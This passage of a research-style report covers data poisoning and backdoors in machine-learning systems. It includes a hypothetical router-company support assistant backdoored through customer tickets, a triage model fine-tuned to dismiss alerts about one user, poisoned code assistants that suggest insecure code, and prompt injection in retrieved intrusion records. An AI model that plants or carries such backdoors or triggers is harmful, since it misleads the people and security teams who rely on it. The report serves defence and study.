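Further training did nearly as well as retraining here, but it typically failed against targeted attacks, which cause only a few errors chosen by the attacker. The router company's problem is closer to this kind of attack. In the film review experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor activated by a trigger word, and none of the methods they tried removed it while keeping the model as useful as a retrained one.

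Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed two explanations and tested them on simpler models. First, poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of clean examples would, so undoing their effect takes more training than the budget allows. Second, poisoned examples move the parameters in a direction that clean data doesn't, so training on more clean data won't reverse the shift.

The researchers also found that a standard check can make unlearning look successful when it isn't. The check looks for signs that the model still retains information from the deleted examples, and most of the methods did well on it. For a more sensitive test, the researchers added faint random noise to some examples and later looked for traces of it in the model. This test showed that none of the methods had completely removed the examples' influence. If a supplier tells the router company that it has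 "unlearned" some poison, the company should ask how the supplier checked.

*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on false labels and backdoors and also found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known poison, removed a BadNets backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

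Selective Synaptic Dampening failed in image tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, possibly because of the kind of poison they used. They made small changes that differed from image to image, whereas BadNets puts the same obvious patch in every poisoned image, so its effect may be concentrated in a few parameters. Unlearning may therefore become a practical remedy for crude backdoors first.

### Three ways to repair the assistant

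The company can train the current model further, retrain without the poisoned tickets, or return to an earlier version. The studies above measure the computation required rather than the cost in money, but the options are easy to compare for a model of this kind.

| Option | What the company needs | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Clean tickets | Perhaps a tenth of the original fine-tuning | The backdoor survives |
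| Retraining without the poison | A list of nearly all the poisoned tickets | The whole fine-tuning run | Some poisoned tickets remain in the data |
| An earlier version | A saved copy from before the attack | Almost no computation, but the loss of everything learned since | The attack began earlier than the company thinks |

Suppose a fine-tuning run takes eight hours. Further training would take less than an hour, but saving seven hours isn't worth the risk that customers keep getting the bad advice. The choice is much harder for a company that pretrains large models. If its run took three months, a tenth of that would be nine days, so the company would have a strong reason to hope that unlearning improves.

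Retraining is the standard remedy, but it depends on finding the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated, the same share as in the router company's tickets. Retraining did not remove the effect even when the researchers had deleted 80% of the manipulated examples. If the company had relied on its text search alone, it would have deleted 240 of the 300 poisoned tickets, also 80%. The retrained model might well have learned the backdoor again from the other 60.

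Restoring an earlier version avoids this problem because nobody has to identify the poison, but the company does need to know when the attack began. It can ask each saved version the customer's question 20 times. The June version gives the bad advice 19 times, the May version 13 times and the April version twice. The March version never does, although it learned from 75 poisoned tickets, too few to have a visible effect in 20 attempts. The attacker's first ticket arrived on 3 February, and the February version is the last one trained without any poisoned tickets.

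The February version has no information about a router that went on sale in April. A sensible plan is to put the February version online immediately, send questions about the new router to staff, and meanwhile retrain on the 29,700 remaining tickets. This is possible only because the company kept its old versions. Companies routinely back up databases and can easily do the same for models and the datasets used to train them.

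### Bringing the assistant back

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring a service in stages, testing the model first and monitoring it more closely than usual afterwards. The team can test the retrained assistant by repeating the customer's question, trying other wordings of the phrase, and running the usual accuracy tests. It can then send the assistant a tenth of the chats for a week and have staff read every answer that mentions security settings.

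For most software flaws, if a tester repeats the original attack and it fails, that is good evidence that the fix works. For a poisoned model, the same test shows that this trigger phrase no longer works, but it gives little evidence about whether others do. The analysts can reduce the danger by reviewing everything else the dozen accounts submitted, but they can't rule out a second attacker with different accounts.

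Repairing the model also doesn't help the 76 customers who received the bad advice, because their firewalls may still be off. The company has to contact them, and it may have to notify regulators, depending on where the customers live and whether anyone broke into their networks.

### Learning from the incident and warning others

The coalition advises holding a review within one or two weeks of resolving an incident, to look for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. For the router company, the main weakness is that any customer could write an answer that the assistant would learn from. The company can fix this by training only on notes that an employee has written or approved. It can also add the phrase to the tests it runs on each new version.

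Security teams normally warn others about a flaw by reporting it to a public catalogue. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. An entry usually names a product and the affected versions, and security teams use scanners to check whether they run one of those versions. The system works well because every copy of a version has the same flaw, and the maker can usually release a corrected version.

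Only one company uses the router assistant, so an entry for it would help nobody else. An entry would be more useful if the poison had been in the public pretrained model, but it would be hard to write. Thousands of organisations might have fine-tuned that model. Some of their versions would have kept the backdoor and others might have lost it. To find out, each organisation would have to test its own version, and it would need to know the trigger to do so. But publishing the trigger would also give it to attackers while the affected organisations had no patch to install.

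Severity is also hard to state because it depends on how the model is used. Bad advice about firewalls hardly matters in a model that writes poems, but it could be disastrous in one that manages a company's network. Some weaknesses also aren't specific to one model. Almost any model that learns from data can learn from poisoned data, so an entry for that weakness would cover nearly every product and could never be closed.

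Jonathan Spring, who co-wrote the CISA post on AI and secure design described earlier, examined these problems with April Galyardt and other colleagues in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2020). They asked what would happen at each stage of handling a flaw, from discovery and reporting to disclosure and response, if flaws in learning algorithms and individual trained models received CVE numbers. They found no clear channel between the researchers who study such flaws and the people who run the affected systems. They thought CVE numbers might help create one, though the existing process would have to change.

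For now, a description of the attack is probably more useful to others than a catalogue entry. The coalition suggests submitting incidents to MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, and mentions the AI Incident Database, which anyone can report to. The router company could explain that an attacker used self-closed tickets to reach its training data, without disclosing the phrase or naming any customer. Another company that trains on its customers' notes could then close the same gap, whatever model it uses.

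## Poisoning of the security tools that analysts rely on

Most security investigations start with a warning from software such as a spam filter, a malware scanner or a program that watches network traffic. Many of these tools now use machine learning, so attackers can poison them too. Attackers who succeed disable a defence that might otherwise have caught them.

Keeping attackers away from the training data is also difficult. A spam filter has to learn from spam, which spammers write, whereas a hospital can refuse to train its model on records from strangers. Malware scanners likewise learn from malware, and intrusion detectors learn from traffic that may include an attack in progress. If the owner stops using such data, the tool falls behind new attacks. The damage can also be hard to notice, because a detector that misses attacks produces fewer alerts, and so does a working detector when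 there are fewer attacks.

### Early attacks on filters and detectors

The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter reported spam as legitimate. About ten years earlier, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) had shown in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could ruin a filter even if every label was correct. They tested SpamBayes, a free filter, and assumed that an organisation regularly retrained it on all its incoming mail. The attacker sent spam full of ordinary words, as in the "meeting" example, but each message contained tens of thousands of them. Adding 101 of these messages to 10,000 others made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

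They also tested a targeted version of the attack, in which a company tries to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. With 300 poisoned messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the bid could change how the filter classified the bid in 60% of cases.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse at classifying 50 other e-mails. This caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the targeted attack because the bid had not arrived yet, so it was not among the 50 test e-mails. The second defence adjusted the scores at which the filter called a message spam or legitimate. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost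 all real spam as "unsure".

The same research group also attacked a network monitor. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used traffic data from Abilene, a network with 12 main hubs. The monitor learned the normal pattern of traffic between the hubs and flagged large departures from it. The researchers assumed that an attacker controlled one hub and planned to flood a particular route the following week. The attacker first added varying amounts of junk traffic to that route, so the monitor learned that traffic there normally varied a lot. Increasing the route's traffic by an average of 10% raised the share of attacks the monitor missed from 4% to 24%.

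A slower attack worked better. When the attacker increased the traffic by only 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of avoiding detection reached 50%. The researchers called this the "Boiling Frog" strategy. Each time the monitor was retrained on the latest traffic, the previous increase became part of its baseline for normal traffic. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) then proposed a defence, and reported that poisoning also disrupted the monitor's balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

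*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates how to plant backdoors in malware scanners. Security companies often get training files from platforms where anyone can upload a program and a group of antivirus products labels it. An attacker can't control those labels but can upload harmless programs that share an unusual combination of properties. The scanner learns to associate that combination with harmless software, and the attacker then gives malware the same properties so that the scanner will classify it as harmless.

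In one experiment, researchers poisoned 1% of a malware scanner's training files (6,000 of 600,000), using a trigger made of 8 of the 2,351 file properties the scanner examined. The scanner then caught less than 3% of the malware carrying the trigger, though it had previously caught all of that malware. Its accuracy on other files fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

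That attacker could change any property, which isn't possible if the software has to keep working. When Severi and colleagues limited the attacker to 17 properties that their tool could change without breaking a Windows program, and let him study the scanner only by sending it files, the scanner still caught about 45% of the marked malware. They also tried several defences but had difficulty stopping the attack completely, especially when the poisoned files resembled ordinary harmless software.

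### Language models that sort alerts

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, so some use language models to decide which ones to dismiss. In a hypothetical scenario from *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025), a team protecting critical infrastructure downloads a fine-tuned model because it scores well on a security benchmark. An attacker has trained the model to dismiss alerts about a user called Alice, so anyone who takes over her account can act without the team noticing.

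The researchers wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, and added 100 malicious alerts about Alice labeled "benign". They fine-tuned two models on about 90% of this data and tested them on the rest and on another 100 malicious alerts about Alice.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on general test alerts | Malicious alerts about Alice dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
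| | Clean data | 96% | 20% |
| | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | No fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| | Clean data | 86% | 71% |
| | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen describe the result as a perfect backdoor in a model that otherwise seems much improved. The attack made both models worse at handling Alice's alerts, though the clean Qwen model already dismissed 71% of them.

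It is less clear that the poisoned models still worked on alerts about other users. If 19 of 110 alerts (a tenth of the 1,100) were labelled "malicious", a model that called every alert malicious would score 17.3%, and one that called every alert benign would score 82.7%. The Qwen model scored 17.3% before fine-tuning, and both poisoned models scored 82.7%. The poisoned models may therefore have called every alert benign, whichever user it was about. The researchers don't report how many malicious alerts about other users the models caught, so their results can't rule this out.

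A team could easily detect a fault that crude by measuring accuracy on malicious alerts separately. If the models had dismissed only Alice's alerts, the team could still find the fault by changing the names on alerts. For example, it could submit each of 10 confirmed malicious alerts under the names of all 250 employees. At one second each, the 2,500 tests would take about 42 minutes, and the models would dismiss all 10 alerts under Alice's name. But this works only if the team thinks to vary whatever triggers the fault.

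Karlsen and Eilertsen tested no defences. They recommend considering the reputation of a model's supplier and assessing the risks before letting a model make automatic decisions.

### An intrusion detector with a poisoned library

A language model can also compare new network traffic with records of past attacks in a retrieval store. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that finds the five most similar records among 2,000 and uses them to classify the traffic. The attacker labels records of real attacks "benign" and adds them to the store, which he could reach through an outside threat feed or a library that several security teams share.

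The defence checks whether each record looks more like its stated type of traffic or another type, and moves suspicious records down the list. The table shows the average F1 score across ten types of traffic, where 1 is perfect.

| Poisoned records added, relative to the store's size | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
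| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

Apurba and colleagues report that the defended system "recovered" 57% of its performance at the highest poison rate, meaning that its score was 57% of the score before any poisoning. Without the defence, the system kept 62%. At poison rates of 5% and above, the defence restored no performance and usually made the system slightly worse, probably because moving records down the list also displaced useful ones.

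Having the model read several records seems to have helped more. Adding one or two poisoned records had no measurable effect, since the model usually read enough genuine ones alongside them. In a separate test of prompt injection, an instruction hidden in one record changed the model's answer to "benign" in at most 2.4% of cases when the model read five records, but in 35% to 55% when it read only that one.

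Even without poisoning, the system performed much worse than XGBoost, a conventional classifier, which scored 0.678 on the same traffic. Apurba and colleagues therefore suggest using the language model alongside a conventional detector, partly because the language model can explain its decisions.

### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

Web application firewalls inspect requests before they reach a website. Most rely on fixed rules that describe known attacks. Some also learn what normal requests look like and block everything else. For example, a firewall might learn that usernames contain only letters and numbers, then block a username containing the punctuation needed for SQL injection.

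*WAPP* (2026) tested how much poison it takes to corrupt these learned rules. The attacker only needs to send requests that the existing firewall lets through and the website accepts. The researchers used a practice website and 990 legitimate requests, and measured how many of ten attacks the learned rule for usernames then allowed.

| Poison rate | Approximate poison count | Attacks allowed |
|---|---|---|
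| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

The study's main defence is a trust filter that limits what the firewall can learn. It ignores requests that the fixed rules flagged or the website rejected. It creates a rule for a page only after at least 50 requests from at least 50 internet addresses, spread over at least 12 hours. It also allows a punctuation mark in a field only if the mark appears in at least 90% of the values people enter there.

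On a separate set of 1,196 artificial requests, about 10% of them poisoned, the full filter reduced the share of attacks allowed from 35% to 9%. The study's combined measure of resistance, which also counts how many learned rules accept at least one attack, rose from 53% to 90%. The limit on punctuation contributed most.

The filter also fully protected the username field at every poison rate tested, up to 10%. But it blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and, on another site, every legitimate comment in a free-text field. In a separate test on that site, the punctuation limit blocked the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" because too few other comments contained a comma or an exclamation mark.

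The researchers found that allowing any punctuation mark used in at least 10% of usernames stopped the false alarms in a test with 43 names, while the firewall still blocked all 13 real attacks. They did not test this looser setting against poisoning. In an earlier test, an attacker who used 60 addresses got a forbidden character into as many as 50% of values. The 90% limit still blocked the character, but a 10% limit would probably have allowed it.

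### Models that tolerate false labels

Some learning methods tolerate careless or random errors better than others. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of intrusion detector on three public datasets of traffic from connected devices. They assumed an attacker could edit the training data directly, and tried changing labels, disguising attacks as normal traffic and adding two kinds of extreme values.

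False labels did the most damage, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and neural networks were affected most. Random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, were affected less, so a team might get some protection just by choosing one of these methods. Wulnye and colleagues don't give the poison rate, though, so it isn't clear how much data an attacker would have to change. They recommend several defences but didn't test any.

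A type of model that helps against false labels may not help against a carefully designed backdoor. Severi and colleagues found that a malware scanner using gradient boosting was generally easier to poison than their neural network.

### How quickly should a security tool learn?

A tool that retrains every night can learn about a new attack the next day, but it can learn from poisoned data just as quickly. Waiting longer to retrain gives people time to notice false data, correct labels and remove material from suspicious accounts, but the tool also learns about new attacks later. None of these experiments measured how much protection a longer wait provides.

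Suppose a security company trains its malware scanner only on files that are at least 30 days old. By then, antivirus products may have corrected some of the original labels. But for the first month after a new type of malware appears, the scanner can recognize it only if it resembles an older type. The wait also does little against the backdoor that Severi and colleagues tested, because the poisoned programs really are harmless, so their labels need no correction.

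Fixed rules can cover part of that gap. The company can send out a signature for the new malware within hours, while the learning system waits. A team that uses a language model to sort alerts can also require a person to read any alert about a known password-stealing tool, whatever the model outputs. An attacker can't change these rules by poisoning the model, but can still look for something they don't cover.

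*WAPP* provides some evidence for combining fixed rules with learned ones. The researchers disguised 11 attacks to get past the fixed rules, and five succeeded. When they sent those five to two fields that accepted only simple values, the learned rules blocked them all. If an attacker had poisoned the learned rules, the fixed rules would still have stopped the other six attacks.

The firewall's trust filter also prevents it from learning rules for pages with few users. A page that only 20 employees use, each from one address, will never reach the required 50 addresses. The team could lower the minimum for that page, but an attacker would then need fewer addresses to influence the rule. Staff could instead write the rule by hand, which takes more work but doesn't depend on data an attacker could poison.

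Waiting wouldn't stop the slow attack on the network monitor either, because each week's change was small. Three weekly increases of 5% compound to about 16%, so the owner might notice the attack by comparing this week's traffic with a trusted record from a month ago instead of last week's. An analyst would then also have to investigate some legitimate growth. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* supports limits of this general kind. It calculated that an unconstrained attacker can poison one type of continually learning detector effectively, but that suitable constraints can make this "arbitrarily difficult".

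A trusted test set lets a team retrain often without deploying every new version. Suppose the team keeps 500 confirmed attacks that never enter the training data. Each night it tests the new model on them and keeps the old model if the new one misses more. This would catch a broad loss of detection within a day, but it would miss a secret trigger, just as the test by Nelson and colleagues missed the attack on a future bid. The team also has to add recent attacks, or the set will gradually come to measure how well the model detects old ones.

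### How realistic the attacks are

The firewall and spam attacks require the least access, since anyone can send a web request or an e-mail. But *WAPP* put its poisoned requests directly into the training data, while a real attacker would first have to get them past the existing rules. The spam attack was conspicuous. When the poisoned messages were 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together. A limit on message length might have stopped them, though the targeted version of the attack could use much shorter messages.

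Anyone can upload files to a malware-sharing platform, but the number needed may be a serious obstacle. Commercial scanners learn from tens to hundreds of millions of files, according to Severi and colleagues. An attacker who had to poison 1% of a training set of 100 million files would need a million. If the number of poisoned files mattered more than their share, as it did for some language models, 6,000 might be enough. The experiments used training sets of only one size for each type of file, so they don't show which matters more. Companies may also train on files that their own staff have checked.

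The network attack requires control of a hub, so the attacker must already have broken into an important part of the network. Changing the labels in an intrusion detector's training data normally requires a similar break-in or an insider, and access control offers real protection against both. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that signed records and human review would normally prevent an attacker from poisoning the retrieval store at the highest rates their paper assumes.

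The attack on alert sorting works only if the team downloads a stranger's model. A team that trains its own model on alerts its analysts have labelled avoids that risk but may face another that none of these experiments tested. An attacker who controls Alice's account could spend months triggering harmless alerts, such as by logging in at odd hours or running unusual but legitimate programs. The analysts would correctly label each alert benign, and the model might learn to dismiss any alert from Alice's account. The attacker would need no access to the training data, and a reviewer would find no false labels to correct.

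## What analysts know and what adapting requires

An analyst who correctly closes one of Alice's alerts as harmless also creates a training example, perhaps without realising it. Analysts can't protect training data if they don't know where it comes from. Most studies of the people who build and secure these systems have found that few understand poisoning well, though nearly all the studies questioned developers rather than analysts.

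### Worried but unprepared

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is the study that asked security staff most directly, though it is now six years old. It draws on interviews at 28 organisations, each with the developer in charge of the models and the person in charge of security. Asked which of 11 attacks would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack, and another four chose backdoored models, which were listed separately. But only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Nearly nine in ten said they lacked the right tools. One analyst named phishing and malware as the top threat and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

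Many of the analysts also believed that TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras, the standard free libraries for building models, were already secure against such attacks. They were used to ordinary software, where they expect a large company to test a library thoroughly before releasing it. Such testing doesn't prevent poisoning, because a library fits a model to whatever data the developer supplies. If that data is poisoned, a model built with a flawless library will still learn the wrong answer to "amber light loop".

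In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at small European companies and had them draw how data moved through one of their projects and where an attacker might strike. Many confused attacks on learning with ordinary break-ins. One, asked about backdoors, thought of malicious Python packages. Another assumed that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although an attacker could have uploaded data like any other user.

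Seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and four thought somebody else was responsible. One participant accepted that some users might try to abuse his company's image uploads, but he wasn't concerned about poisoning because the company had "not observed that much yet". That is a weak reason, since a company that doesn't look for poisoning will rarely observe any.

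More encouragingly, several companies already had people reviewing data, or retrained their models often, without thinking of these habits as defences. Participants also tended to describe a whole workflow, with several models and the systems around them, while most academic research examines one model in isolation. Analysts need that wider view to trace a fault through a ticket system, a training program and a chatbot.

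Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners why they considered poisoning relevant or irrelevant. The most common reason for dismissing it, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders had no access to the training data. A hospital that collects its own records can reasonably discount outsiders on these grounds, but its staff and hired labellers could still poison the data. Only 17.3% of participants reported knowledge of all three of machine learning, ordinary security and attacks on machine learning.

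The questionnaire also included a threat the researchers invented, a pattern in the training data that would delete the model after training. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern, which suggests that people can worry about an attack without knowing how it would work.

Training in security may make people take the real attacks more seriously. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found a statistically significant link between concern about these attacks and a background in security, but not a background in machine learning. The two results were close, however. If there were no real link, a result at least as strong as theirs would occur by chance 3.5% of the time for work experience in security and 5.6% for work experience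 in machine learning. These figures are on either side of the usual 5% cut-off, and with only 12 people, one different answer could have moved either across it.

More recent work suggests that knowledge is still patchy. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that the security of these systems still depends largely on what individual practitioners know. It cites an earlier study by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and the Oxford University cyber security centre GCSCC, draws on a workshop and a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. 78% of participants said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain.

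### What has changed since 2020

Siva Kumar and colleagues also listed what security teams lacked. Other organisations have since filled some of these gaps, at least on paper.

| Missing in 2020 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning | MITRE ATLAS provides one, and it includes poisoned training data |
| Playbooks for responding to an attack | The Coalition for Secure AI has published some, but its playbook for poisoned training data stops before containment |
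| Guidance on what to log | The coalition's framework lists what to record for each exchange |
| A way to number and score flaws | Public catalogues still suit ordinary software better than trained models |
| Forensic methods | Shan and colleagues can trace poison in image and malware classifiers, but did not test language models |
| A way to patch a model | Unlearning is unreliable, so teams still have to retrain or restore an earlier version |

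It's much harder to tell whether analysts themselves know more. The later studies differed in both their questions and their participants, so their results can't show a trend. None of them tested how many working analysts could find the fault in a poisoned model.

### Programmers who received poisoned suggestions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment, which involved 30 professional developers from three companies, 12 of whom worked mainly in security. Each had to write code to encrypt social security numbers, fetch records from a database and look up a website's internet address. Ten used an assistant that wrote code from a description in English, ten used one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no assistant.

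The researchers had poisoned the model behind both assistants. The triggers were terms that people doing these tasks would naturally use, such as "sql query". They made the model suggest code that worked but had a well-known security flaw. Nobody told the developers about the poisoning. The table shows how many of them wrote code with each flaw and, in brackets, the share who got it from a poisoned suggestion.

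| Flaw | Assistant that writes code | Assistant that completes code | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Most developers who used the first assistant gave it a short description, skimmed the code it produced and mainly checked that it worked. The second assistant did less harm, largely because its users started by searching the web for examples. When they pasted in a complete example, the assistant had nothing left to suggest.

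Security expertise didn't help much. Among developers who had an assistant, none of the eight security specialists used a safe encryption key, compared with two of the 12 others. One specialist said he was too rushed to make his code secure. These groups are too small to suggest that specialists do worse, but the specialists were clearly vulnerable too.

The experiment had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't fully separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using any assistant. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study that found flaws in about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote, without deliberate poisoning. In the database task, developers with no assistant did just as badly as those with one. The tasks were also unrelated to the participants' jobs, so they may have cared less about security than usual.

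These developers had no reason to be suspicious, and most employees who use a poisoned assistant wouldn't have one either. The researchers also ran an online survey, mostly of students, and 91.9% of those who answered a follow-up question were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks. An analyst who already suspected a fault would presumably look harder, but the experiment didn't test that.

An organisation therefore can't count on its users to notice. But the flaws in this experiment were all familiar types that ordinary code scanners can look for. A scanner can flag a weak encryption mode whether a programmer or a poisoned model wrote it. Existing methods work well here because the scanner checks the output and doesn't need to detect the poisoning.

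### What analysts have to learn

To deal with poisoning, analysts first have to know how their organisation's models learn. The drawing task that Bieringer and colleagues used would be a good start. An analyst at the router company could draw the data's path with the engineer who trains the assistant. Beside each source, they would write who can add to it, who checks it, and when the next training run will use it. The analyst would need no mathematics to see the problem with one arrow, which would lead from tickets that customers had closed themselves to the training set, with nobody checking them in between.

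The analyst also needs access to the data and the training logs. Siva Kumar and colleagues described machine-learning systems as "illegible" to analysts, who got no information about how the systems were running. They recommended sending records of important events to the same place as the organisation's other security logs. The router company could test this access by asking an analyst which tickets in the June training set came from a particular account. If she has to wait for an engineer to write a program to find out, an investigation begun on a Friday evening will stall until Monday.

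A company that rents a model online won't have these logs, but it could negotiate a contract that requires the supplier to answer such questions during an investigation.

Responsibility has to be clear before an incident. Hershkovitz argues that nobody has overall responsibility for training data and pretrained models, because they pass through so many organisations and shared repositories. The router company can at least define responsibilities within its own organisation by writing down who may stop a training run, who may take the assistant offline, who keeps the old versions, and who deals with outside suppliers.

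Engineers have to adapt too. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls on AI developers to measure security and resilience as well as performance. For example, the router company's engineers could produce a report before each training run showing how many tickets came from each account.

Analysts also need new detection rules. Suppose the router company flags any unusual phrase that appears in at least 20 tickets in a month and in an average of more than three tickets per account. In February the attacker sent 75 tickets from 12 accounts, and about 60 of them, or five per account, contained "amber light loop". The rule would have flagged the phrase before the March training run and before the assistant had given any bad advice. It would also flag some harmless tickets, such as those from a hotel chain that reports the same fault in every building. An attacker with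 300 accounts could evade the rule by sending one ticket from each.

Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested that analysts write such rules in a common format, as they already do for ordinary attacks, so that one team's work can protect others. The router company could share the idea behind its rule and keep the exact thresholds secret.

### Practising on planted backdoors

Confirmed cases are so rare that analysts will have to practise on artificial ones. An engineer at the router company could fine-tune three copies of the assistant and secretly plant a backdoor in none, one or two of them. The analysts would then have a day to examine the models, tickets and logs. The engineer would record whether they found the trigger and the accounts that planted it, how long they took, and whether they blamed an innocent customer. The clean copies are important because analysts who always have something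 to find will not learn when to stop looking.

Kakkad and colleagues built two exercises in which students attack a model by poisoning its training data. In one, a chatbot learns from its conversations, so students can influence it by talking to it. The researchers surveyed students at Carnegie Mellon University and concluded that such exercises are effective at getting people interested in these attacks. That is useful for teaching, but students who are interested in poisoning attacks may still be unable to detect one.

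IAPS recommends that the US government organise much larger exercises. Teams from the intelligence agencies would test the security of the systems used to develop AI, and private companies would try to poison the most advanced models. Hershkovitz also wants to test the people who depend on a model's output, using wargames that give them plausible but unreliable answers. The programmers' experience suggests that many analysts and decision-makers would accept such answers.

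IAPS also proposes a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where developers of the most advanced models and national security agencies would share threat information. A warning about a poisoned public dataset could then reach several developers before their next training runs. But the router company and the hospital are neither advanced developers nor security agencies, so they would still depend on public sources such as ATLAS, or on their suppliers.

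### Working with a model in doubt

A team may suspect for weeks that a model has been poisoned before it can prove it. Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. They should be able to trace each dataset to its source, judge how far to trust it, and decide in advance what to do if they lose that trust.

Doubt about a model can cause harm even if nobody has poisoned it. Hershkovitz argues that if analysts and commanders aren't sure whether a model's advice reflects reality, they will make decisions more slowly and an adversary will gain the initiative. An attacker could therefore benefit merely by claiming to have poisoned a model. An organisation that shuts down its systems after every such claim would be easy to disrupt.

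A hospital could avoid this by matching its response to the evidence. After an unsupported claim, nurses might re-sort a random 50 of each day's 1,000 patients without seeing the model's answers, which would take 100 minutes at two minutes each. If an analyst reproduced a dangerous error, the hospital would stop using the model and have nurses sort everyone. That would take about 33 hours of work a day, or just over four extra nurses on eight-hour shifts. The hospital should find out in advance whether it has them, and practise the change on a quiet day.

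These figures are only illustrations. Hershkovitz says more research is needed on how people and organisations respond to suspected poisoning, so there is little evidence yet about which procedures work best.

### Old controls in new wording

Security teams can adapt faster if new requirements build on controls they already know. One such control is SI-7 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. It requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information it selects, and to take actions it has decided in advance when it finds any. A bank might apply it to the programs on its cash machines.

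For the hospital's training data, the same control could read: "Before each training run, compare the hash of every record with the signed list. If any record fails, stop the run and audit the database." An auditor who can check the bank's version could check this one too. But the control covers only unauthorised changes. The router company let customers close their own tickets, so all 300 poisoned tickets would have passed the check.

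CWE-349, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, fits those tickets better. It describes an old flaw in which a program accepts untrusted data along with trusted data. The router company made this mistake when it trained on customers' notes as if its own staff had written them. Plexal and GCSCC link backdoor poisoning to CWE-349 and to technique AML.T0020 in MITRE ATLAS, which covers poisoned training data. Reporting the attack under these numbers makes it easier for others to find and compare. ATLAS grew out of a list that MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations released in October 2020, the same year Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for such a list.

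NIST's control overlays, still in draft in January 2026, are meant to make this kind of translation official. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is broader and organizes advice about AI under the goals of its general Cybersecurity Framework. Both projects partly meet IAPS's request for voluntary NIST frameworks with concrete technical guidance.

The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in April 2025 and has since turned them into a European Standard. They require developers who train on public data to document where it came from. If researchers later discover that someone poisoned a website, a developer with such records can check whether it trained its model on data from that site.

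Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act goes further because it is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate training data or pretrained components. The hospital's model would probably count as high-risk if it sorted emergency patients, since the Act lists that use, but the router company's assistant probably would not.

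These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amending law had postponed the rules for some high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for others to 2 August 2028. The article also does not specify which measures are enough. A supplier can show that it screened its data and tested its model, but it can't prove that the model has no backdoor.

### Months of training and years of research

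Only part of the work will end once analysts have learned enough, although the phrase "while analysts adapt" implies that all of it will. The times below are rough estimates, because none of these studies measured how long people take to learn these skills.

| Task | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Draw how one model gets its data | Days | Finding the engineers who know |
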